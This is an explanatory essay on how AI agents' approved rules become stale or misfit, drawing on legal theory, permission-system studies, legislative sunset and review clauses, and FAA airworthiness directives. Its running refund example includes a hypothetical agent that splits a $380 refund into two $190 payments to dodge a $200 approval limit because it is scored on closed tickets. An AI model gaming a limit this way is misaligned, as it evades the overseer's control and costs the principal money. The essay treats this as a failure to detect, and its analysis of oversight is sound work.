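# Detecting and revising stale rules when AI agents meet situations their approved policies did not anticipate

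## How an approved rule comes to misfit the situation

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, such as by sending messages, moving files or paying out money, without approval for each step. Its overseer is the person or body that approves its rules and can change them. An approved rule is a standing instruction that permits, requires or forbids a kind of action. The overseer approves it once, and the agent applies it to many cases. Eventually the agent meets a misfit, which is a case where the rule gives no answer or where following it gives a result the overseer would reject. A clerk might handle a misfit wrongly once and then mention it to a colleague, but an agent can repeat the error several thousand times before anyone checks.

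Institutions dealt with stale rules long before AI agents existed. Legislatures put expiry dates on statutes, and aviation authorities order inspections when a part fails in service. Engineers have since added software that checks whether a rule's conditions still hold, detectors for unfamiliar inputs, and agents that ask their overseers questions. These mechanisms differ considerably in how early they warn of a problem, and timing is the most important difference for a system that acts hundreds of times a day.

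### Why overseers approve rules instead of single acts

The alternative to a rule is to approve each action as it comes. An online shop's agent might make 500 decisions a day under the rule "refund up to $200 without asking when the carrier marks a parcel lost". In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds an action. At that pace, approving all 500 decisions would take the shop's overseer a little over an hour a day. The shop could spare the hour, but the overseer is unlikely to stay attentive throughout.

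The most detailed numbers on this come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. In a controlled test, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more prompts. The shop's overseer would reach the fiftieth prompt a tenth of the way into each day. The exact rates deserve some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic reviewer, and the testers were not working on their own code.

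*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes per-action oversight as already strained by approval fatigue, the habit of confirming actions without reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without approval prompts.

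Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users have written a standing rule that allows some class of shell commands. Many of those rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that societies have to control large groups mainly through general rules rather than separate directions to each individual.

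A rule decides many cases at once, most of which the overseer has not seen, and people seem to sense this when they write one. Another group in Yan's experiment began the day by setting four standing rules, for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decisions for later. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach (actions outside the assigned task) than the group that had to approve everything. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, 133 did so because the participant said yes at the prompt. For private data, "never" would have stopped every unwanted action without blocking any required one, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Yan suggests that keeping the choice open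 may have seemed reasonable to people who did not know which future cases their rule would cover.

The experiment has weaknesses. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the initial randomised sample gives a similar result, and no real money or data was at stake. The session also lasted only about eleven minutes, too short for a rule to go out of date. Research on permission systems has likewise tended not to address outdated rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents let users modify a policy over time, an option largely missing from the proposals.

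### Why general rules fail in particular cases

The classic account is in Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle argues that law has to speak universally even about some matters on which no universal statement is correct, so it states "what holds for the most part" and is sometimes wrong. He attributes the error to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or the legislator, so even a well-drafted rule can misfit. When a case arises that the general statement does not cover, he says the right course is to correct the omission by adding what the legislator would have said had he been present and known of the case. Aristotle calls this correction equity and likens it to the lead measure used by builders on Lesbos, which bends to the shape of the stone. The remedy depends on there being an answer to what the legislator would have said.

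Hart is less confident of that. He argues that people who make rules for the future cannot foresee every case, and that this leaves their aims partly undecided. A council that bans vehicles from a park has cars and buses in mind, and has decided that quiet matters more than they do. It has not decided whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children in an electric toy car, since the question never came up. When the toy car arrives, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the council's aim more definite. Hart calls this the open texture of general rules. They are easy to apply in most ordinary cases, but at some point it becomes unclear how they apply. A drafter can define every word so strictly that no case is in doubt, but this settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". If Hart is right, an agent that tries to work out what its overseer wanted in an unforeseen case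 may be looking for an aim that does not exist yet, and that only the overseer can supply.

Open texture concerns words whose application is doubtful, but a rule can also misfit a situation when its wording is clear. Lon Fuller answered Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park with a military truck, in perfect working order, that a group of patriots wants to mount there as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but that Fuller insisted one must still consult the rule's purpose to know whether it applies. Someone who checks the rule only for ambiguous wording will miss this problem.

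Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it, and the two rarely coincide. "No dogs allowed" in a restaurant is over-inclusive, since it turns away a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive, since it does not exclude bears or pigs. Even a rule that fits its justification perfectly may fail in a circumstance "neither imagined nor imaginable" when it was drafted. A rule differs from a rule of thumb because it is entrenched, meaning that the decision-maker follows it even where it covers too much or too little. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, notes that Schauer does not count such rules as defective. A counter-instance raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

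An overseer should therefore expect some poor results from a good rule. The shop knows that a few parcels the carrier marks lost will turn up after all, and it accepts those refunds because checking each one would cost more. Those refunds are not misfits, since the overseer would not reject them. It is harder to settle who may correct the rule when a real misfit appears. Schauer describes a police officer who may cite drivers for exceeding 55 miles an hour. She decides how fast the car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or whom to excuse. If she were told only to "ensure safe driving", most of the power to decide those things would pass to her.

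The shop faces the same choice. If its agent may set the refund rule aside whenever the result looks wrong, the overseer has approved the agent's judgement more than a rule. If the agent may never set the rule aside, it will apply the rule even when it doesn't fit. The agent could instead escalate, which means passing the decision to the overseer rather than acting, but this only helps when someone or something has recognised the misfit.

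### The policy gap

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give the problem a formal statement for agents that call software tools. Let Σ be the set of states, where a state σ comprises the database records, the conversation so far and the system settings. Let Act be the set of concrete tool calls, such as "refund $150 on order 812". A policy maps each pair of a state and an action to "permit" or "deny". The written policy is π_spec and the policy that the organisation actually wants is π_req. The policy gap is the set of pairs on which they disagree:

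Gap(π_spec, π_req) = { (σ, a) ∈ Σ × Act : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a) }

Under this definition, an agent can fail in two ways. It can take an action that π_spec denies, because it overlooked a rule or reasoned badly, which Choi and colleagues call an execution failure. Or it can follow π_spec and still violate π_req, which they call an alignment failure. In one of their examples, an airline wanted to compensate anyone whose flight was delayed, but its written policy also requires the customer to ask to change the booking. An agent that follows the text denies compensation to a passenger who only complains. Much engineering effort has gone into software that blocks an agent's forbidden actions. Such software can stop an agent from breaking a rule, but it doesn't help when the rule itself is wrong, because it enforces the text as written.

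Choi and colleagues sort the gaps they found into three classes. The first includes the airline's false link between compensation and rebooking. In the second, the agent reads examples in the text as a complete list. The airline's policy says insurance covers cancellation for "health or weather reasons", for instance, but the airline meant unforeseen circumstances generally. The third is prohibitions with a missing exception. For example, a retailer's rule that customers may exchange an item only for a different version of the product leaves no way to replace a broken chair with the same chair. Choi and colleagues then test whether an agent can narrow such gaps from a developer's corrections.

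In all of these cases, the gap was there from the start and π_req stays fixed. In deployment, π_req can change. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user's preferences may shift with circumstances, for example when a party the user trusted becomes untrusted. A rule can also start to misfit when nobody's preferences change. A gap does no harm as long as the agent never meets the states in it, but the world can change so that the agent meets them daily.

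The definition omits cases that no rule covers, which matter in practice. A function that returns only "permit" or "deny" cannot indicate that the rules give no answer, so whoever builds the agent has to choose a default. Yan's software, which connects standing rules to an agent's tools, prompts the user when a rule is missing. If the default were "permit" or "deny" instead, the builder would be deciding every case the overseer forgot.

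### Three misfits of one refund rule

The shop's rule can misfit in three ways.

*Case A* involves a stale rule, one that fitted when it was approved but misfits now because something it relied on has changed. When the overseer approved the rule, the carrier searched for ten days before marking a parcel lost. It now marks a parcel lost after 48 hours without a scan. Many of these parcels are merely late, and their buyers receive both the refund and the goods. As with Fuller's truck, the rule's wording clearly applies, because the carrier did mark the parcel lost. The record the agent reads also looks the same as it did the month before.

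*Case B* is an unforeseen case. Customs seizes a parcel, so the carrier has not lost it but will not deliver it, and the rule has no clause for this. The overseer never considered such parcels when approving the rule. Aristotle would ask what the overseer would have said about such a parcel, but Hart would reply that the shop may not yet have a view on who should bear the loss.

*Case C* is an exploited gap, a misfit that the agent uses to score better on its task while keeping to the rule's wording. The carrier loses a parcel worth $380. The rule requires the agent to ask before refunding that amount, but asking keeps the ticket open, and the shop scores the agent on closed tickets. The agent therefore issues two refunds of $190. In the formal terms above, the offending pair consists of the state in which the first refund has already gone out and the action of issuing the second. Software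 that checks each payment without the order's history will not flag either refund.

In cases A and C the agent follows the written rule correctly, so a guard that enforces that rule would allow all of these refunds. In case B the outcome depends on the default for situations the rule does not cover.

### The timeline and the test

Every mechanism for finding rules that don't fit a situation has a trigger, which is the event, date or measurement that causes someone to review the rule. Comparing triggers requires a common timeline, and five moments are enough to define it.

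| Moment | A: carrier changes its practice | B: customs seizes a parcel | C: agent splits a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Overseer approves the $200 rule | Same | Same |
| Start of the misfit | Carrier begins to mark parcels lost after 48 hours | The ticket for the seized parcel reaches the agent | The first $190 goes out, with $190 still owing |
| First action under it | Refund for a parcel that is only late | The agent refunds or refuses | The second $190 goes out |
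| Discovery | Overseer learns that "lost" has changed its meaning | Overseer learns that the rule omits seizures | Overseer learns that the limit applies per payment |
| Revised rule in force | For example, refund ten days after the last scan | A clause on seizures | A limit per order |

A detection mechanism succeeds if it discovers the misfit before the agent first acts under it. When it fails, detection delay measures how badly. Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of the misfit and its discovery. Suppose that after the carrier's change, a tenth of the shop's 500 daily decisions are refunds for parcels that are only late. A review thirty days later will find 1,500 of these refunds.

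The time available for a warning differs greatly between the cases. At 500 decisions a day, the agent makes one about every three minutes around the clock, so the first wrong refund may come within minutes of the carrier's new practice taking effect. But the carrier must have decided on the change beforehand, and an overseer who heard of the decision could revise the rule before the misfit began. With the seized parcel there is no advance notice, so the warning has to come while the agent is handling the ticket. With the split refund, the agent itself creates the misfit, and the two payments may be a second or less apart. Someone would have to find the flaw by studying the rule, or stop the second payment as the agent attempts it.

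A mechanism that raised an alarm at every decision would pass the test but be worthless, because the overseer would go back to clicking through 500 prompts. False alarms therefore count against a mechanism. Discovery also requires the overseer to understand that the rule misfits, and a prompt alone does not ensure that. The rule-writers in Yan's experiment saw 199 prompts for overreaching actions and approved two thirds of them. A mechanism that fails the test may still be worth having if it cuts the delay from a month to an afternoon. Even after discovery, harm can continue until the revised rule is in force, depending on the interim default, which is what the agent does while the doubtful rule is under review.

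## Sunset clauses and periodic review

The simplest trigger is a date that the overseer sets when approving the rule. It arrives whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Governments attach dates to rules in two ways. A sunset clause ends a regulation after a set number of years unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause only calls for an evaluation, during which the regulation stays in force. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study by RAND Europe and the University of Potsdam, examines both types of clause in nine countries and the European Union.

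### What happens on the date

Suppose the shop's overseer approves the refund rule on 1 January and gives it a date of 30 June. Under a sunset clause, the software that supplies the agent's rules deletes the permission at midnight on that date unless the overseer has renewed it. Under a review clause, the overseer gets a reminder, and the agent keeps issuing refunds even if the overseer doesn't read it until September. Either way, the agent follows the rule for the six months before the date, and nothing the carrier does in that time makes the date earlier.

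*After the sunset* (2013) distinguishes permanent from temporary legislation by the default, which is what happens to a law if nobody acts. Underhill and Ayres (2022) point out in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that when a law expires by default, the burden of persuasion falls on whoever wants to keep it. They also describe conditional sunsets, which make a law's survival depend on an evaluation. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, periodically compare the actual costs and benefits of major regulations with the optimistic forecasts behind them. The equivalent for an agent would be a rule that expires unless someone other than its author has checked its results.

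A legislature can also schedule regular reviews of a whole government. *There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) describes how this works in Texas. Each state agency first evaluates itself. The staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission then analyze the agency's performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. According to Wegrich and colleagues, Texas allows 12 years between reviews, while some German states allow five for their laws and regulations.

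An overseer might approve a looser rule if it has an expiry date. Underhill and Ayres tested a similar idea by randomly assigning 1,639 US adults to judge a proposed law with no sunset, a standard sunset or a conditional one. Sunsets did not raise support overall, though they made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, with no matching effect among conservatives. The laws were hypothetical and the participants faced no consequences from them, so this is weak evidence about overseers.

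### What a lapsed rule leaves behind

Whether a rule can safely expire depends on what the agent does without it. When the refund permission lapses, the agent can no longer issue refunds on its own authority. Several hundred tickets may be waiting for the overseer after a long weekend, which delays refunds for buyers whose parcels really are lost, but no money has gone out wrongly.

Suppose the shop's rule "never send a refund to a card other than the one that paid" also lapses on the same day. If the agent treats anything the rules do not forbid as allowed, a thief who has broken into a customer's account can have the refund sent to his own card. Expired requirements are even harder to notice. If "record the carrier's reference number with every refund" lapses, the agent stops recording the numbers, and no customer will complain.

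Legislatures have had the same problem. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons had a sunset clause and lapsed ten years later, and Underhill and Ayres mention failed efforts to revive it. An overseer can avoid such gaps by deciding in advance what an expired rule becomes. For example, permissions and prohibitions can both become "ask", as already happens in Yan's software when a rule is missing. The drawback is that people get more prompts and soon stop reading them.

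Governments often want the reverse of what the shop wants. Regulations mostly restrict businesses, and many supporters of sunsets would like a restriction to disappear if nobody defends it. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* examines a rule of this kind, which the US Department of Health and Human Services issued in the final weeks of the first Trump administration. The department would have had to decide which of its regulations significantly affected small businesses and other small entities, then review each of those for continuing need, complaints, complexity, overlap with other regulations, and changes in technology, economics or law. A regulation would have expired ten years after its issue if the department had not finished this work by then, though older regulations had a five-year grace period.

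The Biden administration withdrew that rule before it took effect. President Trump's Executive Order 14270, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025), revived the idea. It requires a group of energy and environmental agencies to set existing regulations to expire in about a year, and allows extensions of up to five years at a time.

Brookings objects that the health department's scheme would have let officials rescind a regulation by doing nothing, without giving reasons or hearing from the public. The objection also applies to an agent's rules. If a permission lapses because the overseer was busy, the lapse does not show whether the rule still fits, and the overseer will probably renew it in a hurry when the tickets pile up.

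### North Carolina's review of its rulebook

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Periodic review and expiration of existing rules*, which sets out a 2013 reform, requires every state agency to review its rules at least once every ten years. A rule that an agency fails to review expires, unless it implements federal law. The state has kept unusually detailed records of this mass review.

In the first round, an agency could classify a rule in one of three ways. If it declared the rule unnecessary, the state removed the rule. If it declared the rule necessary and of substantive public interest, it had to readopt the rule as if it were new, with public comment. If it declared the rule necessary but without substantive public interest, the rule stayed in the code unchanged.

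The running totals below come mainly from the John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank that had argued for the reform. The December figures come from Carolina Journal, the foundation's news outlet. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Periodic Review and Expiration of Existing Rules*, an official table that shares the statute's title, confirms the October figures agency by agency.

| Date | Rules reviewed | Kept unchanged | Sent for readoption | Removed |
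|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 8,017 | 4,850 (60%) | 2,296 (29%) | 871 (11%) |
| December 2016 | 8,964 | 5,550 (62%) | 2,337 (26%) | 1,077 (12%) |
| August 2017 | 11,361 | 7,015 (62%) | 2,918 (26%) | 1,428 (13%) |
| Early 2018 | 13,469 | 8,319 (62%) | 3,517 (26%) | 1,633 (12%) |

Some of the removed rules were certainly stale. Garth Dunklin, who chaired the state's Rules Review Commission, told Carolina Journal that agencies had repealed rules for programmes that had expired more than ten years earlier. He also said that when a commissioner asked agency heads what a particular rule was, they often answered, "I'm not really sure, it's just always been there".

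The totals are still a poor count of stale rules found. An agency may remove a rule that never did any harm, and the table does not distinguish a badly stale rule that an agency rewrote during readoption from one it readopted word for word. A better clue to what the first round missed came in 2023, when, according to the John Locke Foundation, the official who maintains the code told legislators that it contained more than 1,000 rules whose authorising statutes the legislature had repealed. Checking a rule against a list of repealed statutes is about the easiest test for staleness. The foundation blames the option of keeping a rule without review, which agencies used for nearly two thirds of their rules. Some of the repeals may have come after the agency's review, so the review may not have missed all of these rules.

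The legislature abolished that option in 2019, and an agency must now readopt every rule it considers necessary. The second round has since produced the opposite failure. The North Carolina Rules Review Commission's *Rules Review Commission Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that all the rules in three chapters belonging to the Council of State, a body of elected state officials, expired automatically in October 2025 because nobody had completed the review. The official table from the first round lists 13 rules in those chapters, all kept unchanged. Quite possibly, no one read them carefully in either round.

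Readoption is also slow. At the same meeting, the commission gave the Department of Information Technology until February 2029 to readopt rules that the commission had classed as necessary in February 2025. It gave the state's mental health division until January 2031.

### Comparisons between states and countries

North Carolina's experience cannot show whether expiry works better than plain review, because the state used both. Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, compared all fifty US states. They regressed each of six measures of regulation, such as enforcement spending per head and the number of regulations challenged in the state's supreme court, on 15 features of the state's procedures. States with a sunset provision had less regulation on all six measures, though three of the results were significant only at the 10% level. Periodic review without expiry did much less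 well, with review by the agency itself significant on one measure and review by some other body on none.

The journal version, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (Sobel and Dove 2016), also ranks sunset provisions as the most effective procedure. But a comparison of states at one point in time cannot show whether the sunset laws or the lower levels of regulation came first. Voters who dislike regulation may elect legislators who both write fewer rules and pass sunset laws. Two of the study's six measures also cover only 28 states, which is very few for a regression with 15 explanatory variables. Shapiro's *Exploring the relationship between regulatory reform in the states and state regulatory output* found that in 28 states regulatory output varied with politics, and that executive review, legislative review and economic analysis made no difference.

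*An Iridescent Sunset* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) instead followed states from 1963 to 2022. According to Cicero Institute's *New Research*, it separates sunsets for agencies, sunsets for rules, and resets led by a state's executive. The study compared each adopting state's economy with those of states that had not adopted a sunset, and with a weighted blend of other states built to resemble it. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that GDP per head rose by about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The average is meaningfully smaller when he leaves out states without a good match, and some groups of adopters show losses. It is hard to believe that a review procedure could make a state a quarter richer, so the larger figure probably reflects other changes in those states.

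Tennessee's rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Cicero calls this the clearest success among rule-based sunsets, with a gain of about $3,000 in GDP per person after adoption in 1991. Sobel and Dove, however, date the provision to 1982 and report that the legislature renews nearly every rule. From 2005 to 2010, it declined to extend only one. Removing stale rules can hardly explain the gain if so few were removed. The clause could still make agencies draft rules more carefully, but GDP figures can't show whether it does.

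These researchers' institutions have a stake in the answer. The Mercatus Center, which published the 2012 paper, favours lighter regulation, and the Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, promotes sunset laws. A more basic reason for caution is that neither study counted stale rules, and a state could also end up with fewer rules by deleting good ones at random.

Wegrich and colleagues, writing for a foundation interested in better regulation, concluded that sunset and review clauses had so far done little to reduce regulatory burdens. They argue that a deadline mostly mobilises a regulation's defenders, such as the specialist ministry and the interest groups that wanted it, while those who would gain from its repeal lack comparable organisation. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* describes most early US sunset legislation as rubber-stamped for extension. In Israel, though, most of the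 temporary laws that Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied expired, and temporary laws grew from 3.49% of new legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. These expiries don't show that stale laws were detected through review, since a legislature may write a temporary law for a problem it expects to be over soon.

The question a reviewer asks also matters. Wegrich and colleagues found that evaluations mostly check whether a regulation achieves its own goal and pay little attention to its costs. The shop's refund rule would pass such a review after the carrier's change, because buyers are getting their money promptly. Support staff would also defend the rule, since quick refunds reduce complaints. To discover case A, someone has to ask how many of the "lost" parcels later arrived.

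### How often to review

An overseer who does ask the right question still has to decide how often. Let c be the cost of one review and T the interval between reviews in years. Let λ be the number of times a year, on average, that the rule goes stale, and L the loss per year for as long as it stays stale. Reviews then cost c/T a year. If the change comes at a random moment between two reviews, the rule stays stale for T/2 on average, so the expected loss is λLT/2 a year. The total is

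C(T) = c/T + λLT/2

Its derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, is zero at

T* = √(2c/(λL))

At this interval the shop spends as much on reviews as it loses to stale rules. The formula is approximate and works when λT is small, meaning the rule rarely goes stale more than once between reviews. It also assumes that every review finds the misfit and the overseer corrects the rule at once.

For case A, say a review costs $2,000, which pays someone to call the carrier and follow up a sample of refunds. The carrier or something else relevant changes every two years, so λ = 0.5. This time let the agent issue 20 wrong refunds a day, fewer than the 50 assumed earlier, at an average loss of $50 each. L is then $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and

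T* = √(4,000/182,500) ≈ 0.148 years ≈ 54 days

With the cheapest review schedule, the mean detection delay is 27 days, and the agent issues about 540 wrong refunds in that time. The shop's total cost is about $27,000 a year, compared with nearly $50,000 if it reviewed every six months, so the calculation is worth doing. But the cheapest schedule, even when it works perfectly, does not meet the requirement that these mechanisms warn before the first wrong refund.

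If the agent issues 50 wrong refunds a day, the best review interval shrinks to 34 days, but the agent still issues about 850 wrong refunds on average before a review finds the problem. This total rises with volume because the interval depends on a square root, so it shrinks more slowly than the volume grows.

Reviewers also miss things, as North Carolina's did. If each review finds the misfit with probability p, independently of the others, the stale rule gets through (1 − p)/p reviews on average before one catches it. The mean delay becomes T(1/p − 1/2), where T is the interval between reviews. At p = 1/2 and a 54-day interval, the delay is 81 days, which means about 1,620 wrong refunds. The shop should therefore review every 31 days, which cuts the delay to about 47 days. Even this estimate is optimistic, since a reviewer who has overlooked something once is likely to overlook it again.

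The shop can estimate c and L from its books, but it has to guess λ. Medical researchers have measured something similar for written advice. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) checked 17 US guidelines against new evidence and expert opinion. Seven needed a major update and six a minor one. The paper estimated that half of the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years and a tenth after 3.6 years. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews, which are studies that pool the research on a medical question. The median time until new evidence warranted an update was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews reached that point within two years and 15% within one. For 7%, the new evidence had already appeared by the day of publication.

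If the rate is constant, λ is ln 2 divided by the median, so both medians give a λ of about 0.12 or 0.13. A constant rate fits the systematic reviews fairly well. It predicts that 12% will be out of date after one year and 22% after two, slightly fewer than Shojania and colleagues observed. It does not fit the guidelines. At a constant rate, a tenth of them would have been out of date within eleven months, but this took more than three and a half years. Guidelines seem to go out of date slowly at first and faster later, so evenly spaced reviews would waste effort early and be too infrequent later. Shekelle and colleagues recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

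Medical evidence is a loose guide to how often carriers change their practices. If the shop used the figure for systematic reviews, its best review interval would be 108 days, and the average misfit would last 54 days and cause about 1,080 wrong refunds. A stable rule needs fewer reviews, but the overseer then finds out later when it goes stale.

### Software that reads the rulebook

If reviews took less work, they could happen more often, and governments have begun to use AI to review regulations. In 2020, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that software had found nearly 300 citations in its regulations to sections that no longer existed, and more than 50 requirements to submit paper documents in three or four copies (*HHS Launches First-of-Its-Kind Regulatory Clean-Up Initiative Utilizing AI*). Officials at the housing department used a more ambitious tool, from the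 Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks (Washington Post, 2025, *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*). A department employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors.

Neither case tests how well software finds stale rules. A test would need a set of regulations that experts had already judged, and would count both the stale rules the software missed and the sound ones it wrongly flagged. The health department's results do show that software easily finds dead citations, which are visible in the text. A program that matched North Carolina's rules to repealed statutes would presumably have found most of the thousand that remained there.

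In the shop's case, cutting the cost of a review from $2,000 to $20 would shorten the best interval to between five and six days, with about 54 wrong refunds before discovery. The interval shrinks only tenfold when the cost falls a hundredfold, again because of the square root. For the best interval to fall to 72 minutes, the average gap between wrong refunds, a review would have to cost less than a fifth of a cent. The software would also need information from outside the rulebook. The rule "Refund up to $200 without asking when the carrier marks a parcel lost" doesn't mention the carrier's new practice, so a program that has only the rulebook could reread it every hour and find nothing wrong.

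### Seized parcels and split refunds

The formula does not fit case B, because nothing has gone stale. The refund rule never covered parcels seized by customs, so its expiry does not change how the agent treats them. The overseer might think of seizures during a scheduled review if it happens to come before the first such parcel, but hardly anyone lists what a rule leaves out without a prompt. After the first one, a review could find the omission in the records, but only if the reviewer looks at tickets the agent handled without any rule, since a sample of refunds issued under the rule will not include that parcel.

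In case C the gap exists from the day of approval, and the shop loses money as soon as the agent finds it. If the agent finds it in the first week, the shop waits almost the whole first interval for a review, around 50 days instead of the average 27. An early review, perhaps a week after approval, would shorten the wait considerably. The finding that 7% of systematic reviews were already out of date on publication also supports checking rules early. Better still, someone could look for the flaw before approval by asking how an agent could get around the $200 limit. A later reviewer will discover the problem only by adding up the refunds for each order.

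## Airworthiness directives and other revisions triggered by reports

An overseer can review a rule whenever someone reports trouble with it, instead of waiting for a scheduled date. Aviation has the most developed such system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design once, and the manufacturer then builds hundreds or thousands of copies. When a flaw appears in one of them, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft of that design. The directive in effect corrects the original approval. Similarly, the overseer approved the shop's refund rule once, and a flaw in it affects every parcel the agent handles.

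### The two conditions for a directive

Under the regulation in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The second requirement separates a design flaw from a fault in one aircraft. If a mechanic leaves a bolt loose, the airline tightens it, but the FAA has grounds for a directive if the bolt works loose on every aircraft because the designers chose the wrong nut.

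The shop's overseer needs to make the same distinction. Suppose a buyer writes that a "lost" parcel has turned up and asks how to return the refund. The carrier may have made one mistake or changed how it marks parcels. The letter fits both explanations, but only the second calls for a new rule.

A directive applies even to an aircraft whose owner has modified the affected part. If the modification prevents the owner from following the instructions, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method. Shops that bought the same agent would need a similar provision, because a shop that had reworded its refund rule might assume that a warning about the original rule did not apply to it.

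### From a report to a directive

Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA, and accident investigators send it their findings. Flight crews voluntarily submit safety reports, and some airlines share flight recorder data. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the FAA and the industry run a programme that pools 104 data sources. The programme doesn't cover worldwide operations, and engineers sometimes wait months for data they request from it.

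FAA staff filter incoming events against a list of hazard criteria. One or more engineers then make a quick qualitative assessment, using questions listed in *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), the FAA order that governs the process. They ask whether the hazard is urgent, whether an existing directive already covers it, and whether it needs further investigation. If the risk is negligible, the FAA takes no further action but keeps the record so that it can spot trends and reopen the matter if new information arrives. If the hazard is urgent, the FAA can act before it calculates the risk.

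An engineer estimates the risk numerically for cases between these extremes. The case goes to a Corrective Action Review Board if the estimate exceeds two thirds of the FAA's guideline, or if the engineer recommends mandatory action, whatever the estimate. The board includes at least three engineers besides the one presenting the case, and specialists in flight testing, production and aircraft operation. A risk expert who did not perform the analysis must check its assumptions beforehand. If the estimate is above the guideline and the board decides to do nothing, a manager must sign a memo accepting the risk.

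When the board does recommend a directive, the FAA can issue it in one of three ways. It ordinarily publishes a proposal and considers public comments before adopting the rule. If the matter is too urgent for that, it adopts the rule immediately and takes comments afterwards. For risks that require action at once, it issues an emergency directive.

Most directives also give operators a compliance time, during which they can keep flying uncorrected aircraft. To estimate the risk before repair, FAA engineers can add the time needed to issue the directive to half the compliance time, since the average aircraft is repaired about halfway through. If the directive takes six months to issue and operators have a year to comply, the average aircraft flies with the flaw for a year after the board's decision.

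### Estimating the risk

For airliners and business jets, the FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, in a draft revision of the 2011 edition, gives this formula for failures that occur at a constant rate:

R = (F × U × Σ × T) × CP × FIR

F is the number of failures per flight hour, U the hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ the number of aircraft, and T the remaining days of service. The product of these four is the expected number of failures. CP, the conditional probability, is the chance that a failure leads to an accident, and FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the share of people exposed to the accident who die. The result, R, is in "weighted events", so an accident that kills half the people aboard counts as 0.5. Multiplying R by the number of people aboard gives the expected number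 of deaths.

Suppose a pump fails once in a million flight hours, and 500 aircraft will each fly eight hours a day for another 20 years. The fleet will fly 29.2 million hours, so the FAA should expect 29.2 failures. If one failure in 500 causes an accident, and each accident kills half the people aboard, R is 29.2 × 0.002 × 0.5, or about 0.029. With 160 people on each aircraft, that means about 4.7 expected deaths.

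The draft handbook has the following guidelines. They inform the board's decision without dictating it.

| Measure | Guideline | What it helps the FAA decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk if nobody corrects the flaw | 3 deaths for aircraft carrying 150 or more people; otherwise 0.02 weighted events | Whether the flaw is a safety issue |
| Individual risk if nobody corrects the flaw | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Whether the flaw is a safety issue |
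| Fleet risk during the correction | Usually 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events; 1 death or 0.0067 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | How long the correction may take |
| Individual risk during the correction | 1 in a million per flight hour | Whether to consider urgent action |
| Individual risk during the correction | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Whether passenger flights should stop |

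The faulty pump exceeds the fleet guideline, although the risk to each passenger is only one in a billion per flight hour. Reaching three expected deaths would take nearly 13 years, which leaves ample time for an ordinary directive. The fleet measure matters for agents too, because a wrong refund that is very rare on any one ticket can still cost a lot across several years of tickets.

Parts that wear out need a different calculation, because their failure rate rises with age. Engineers usually model metal fatigue with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by age t is

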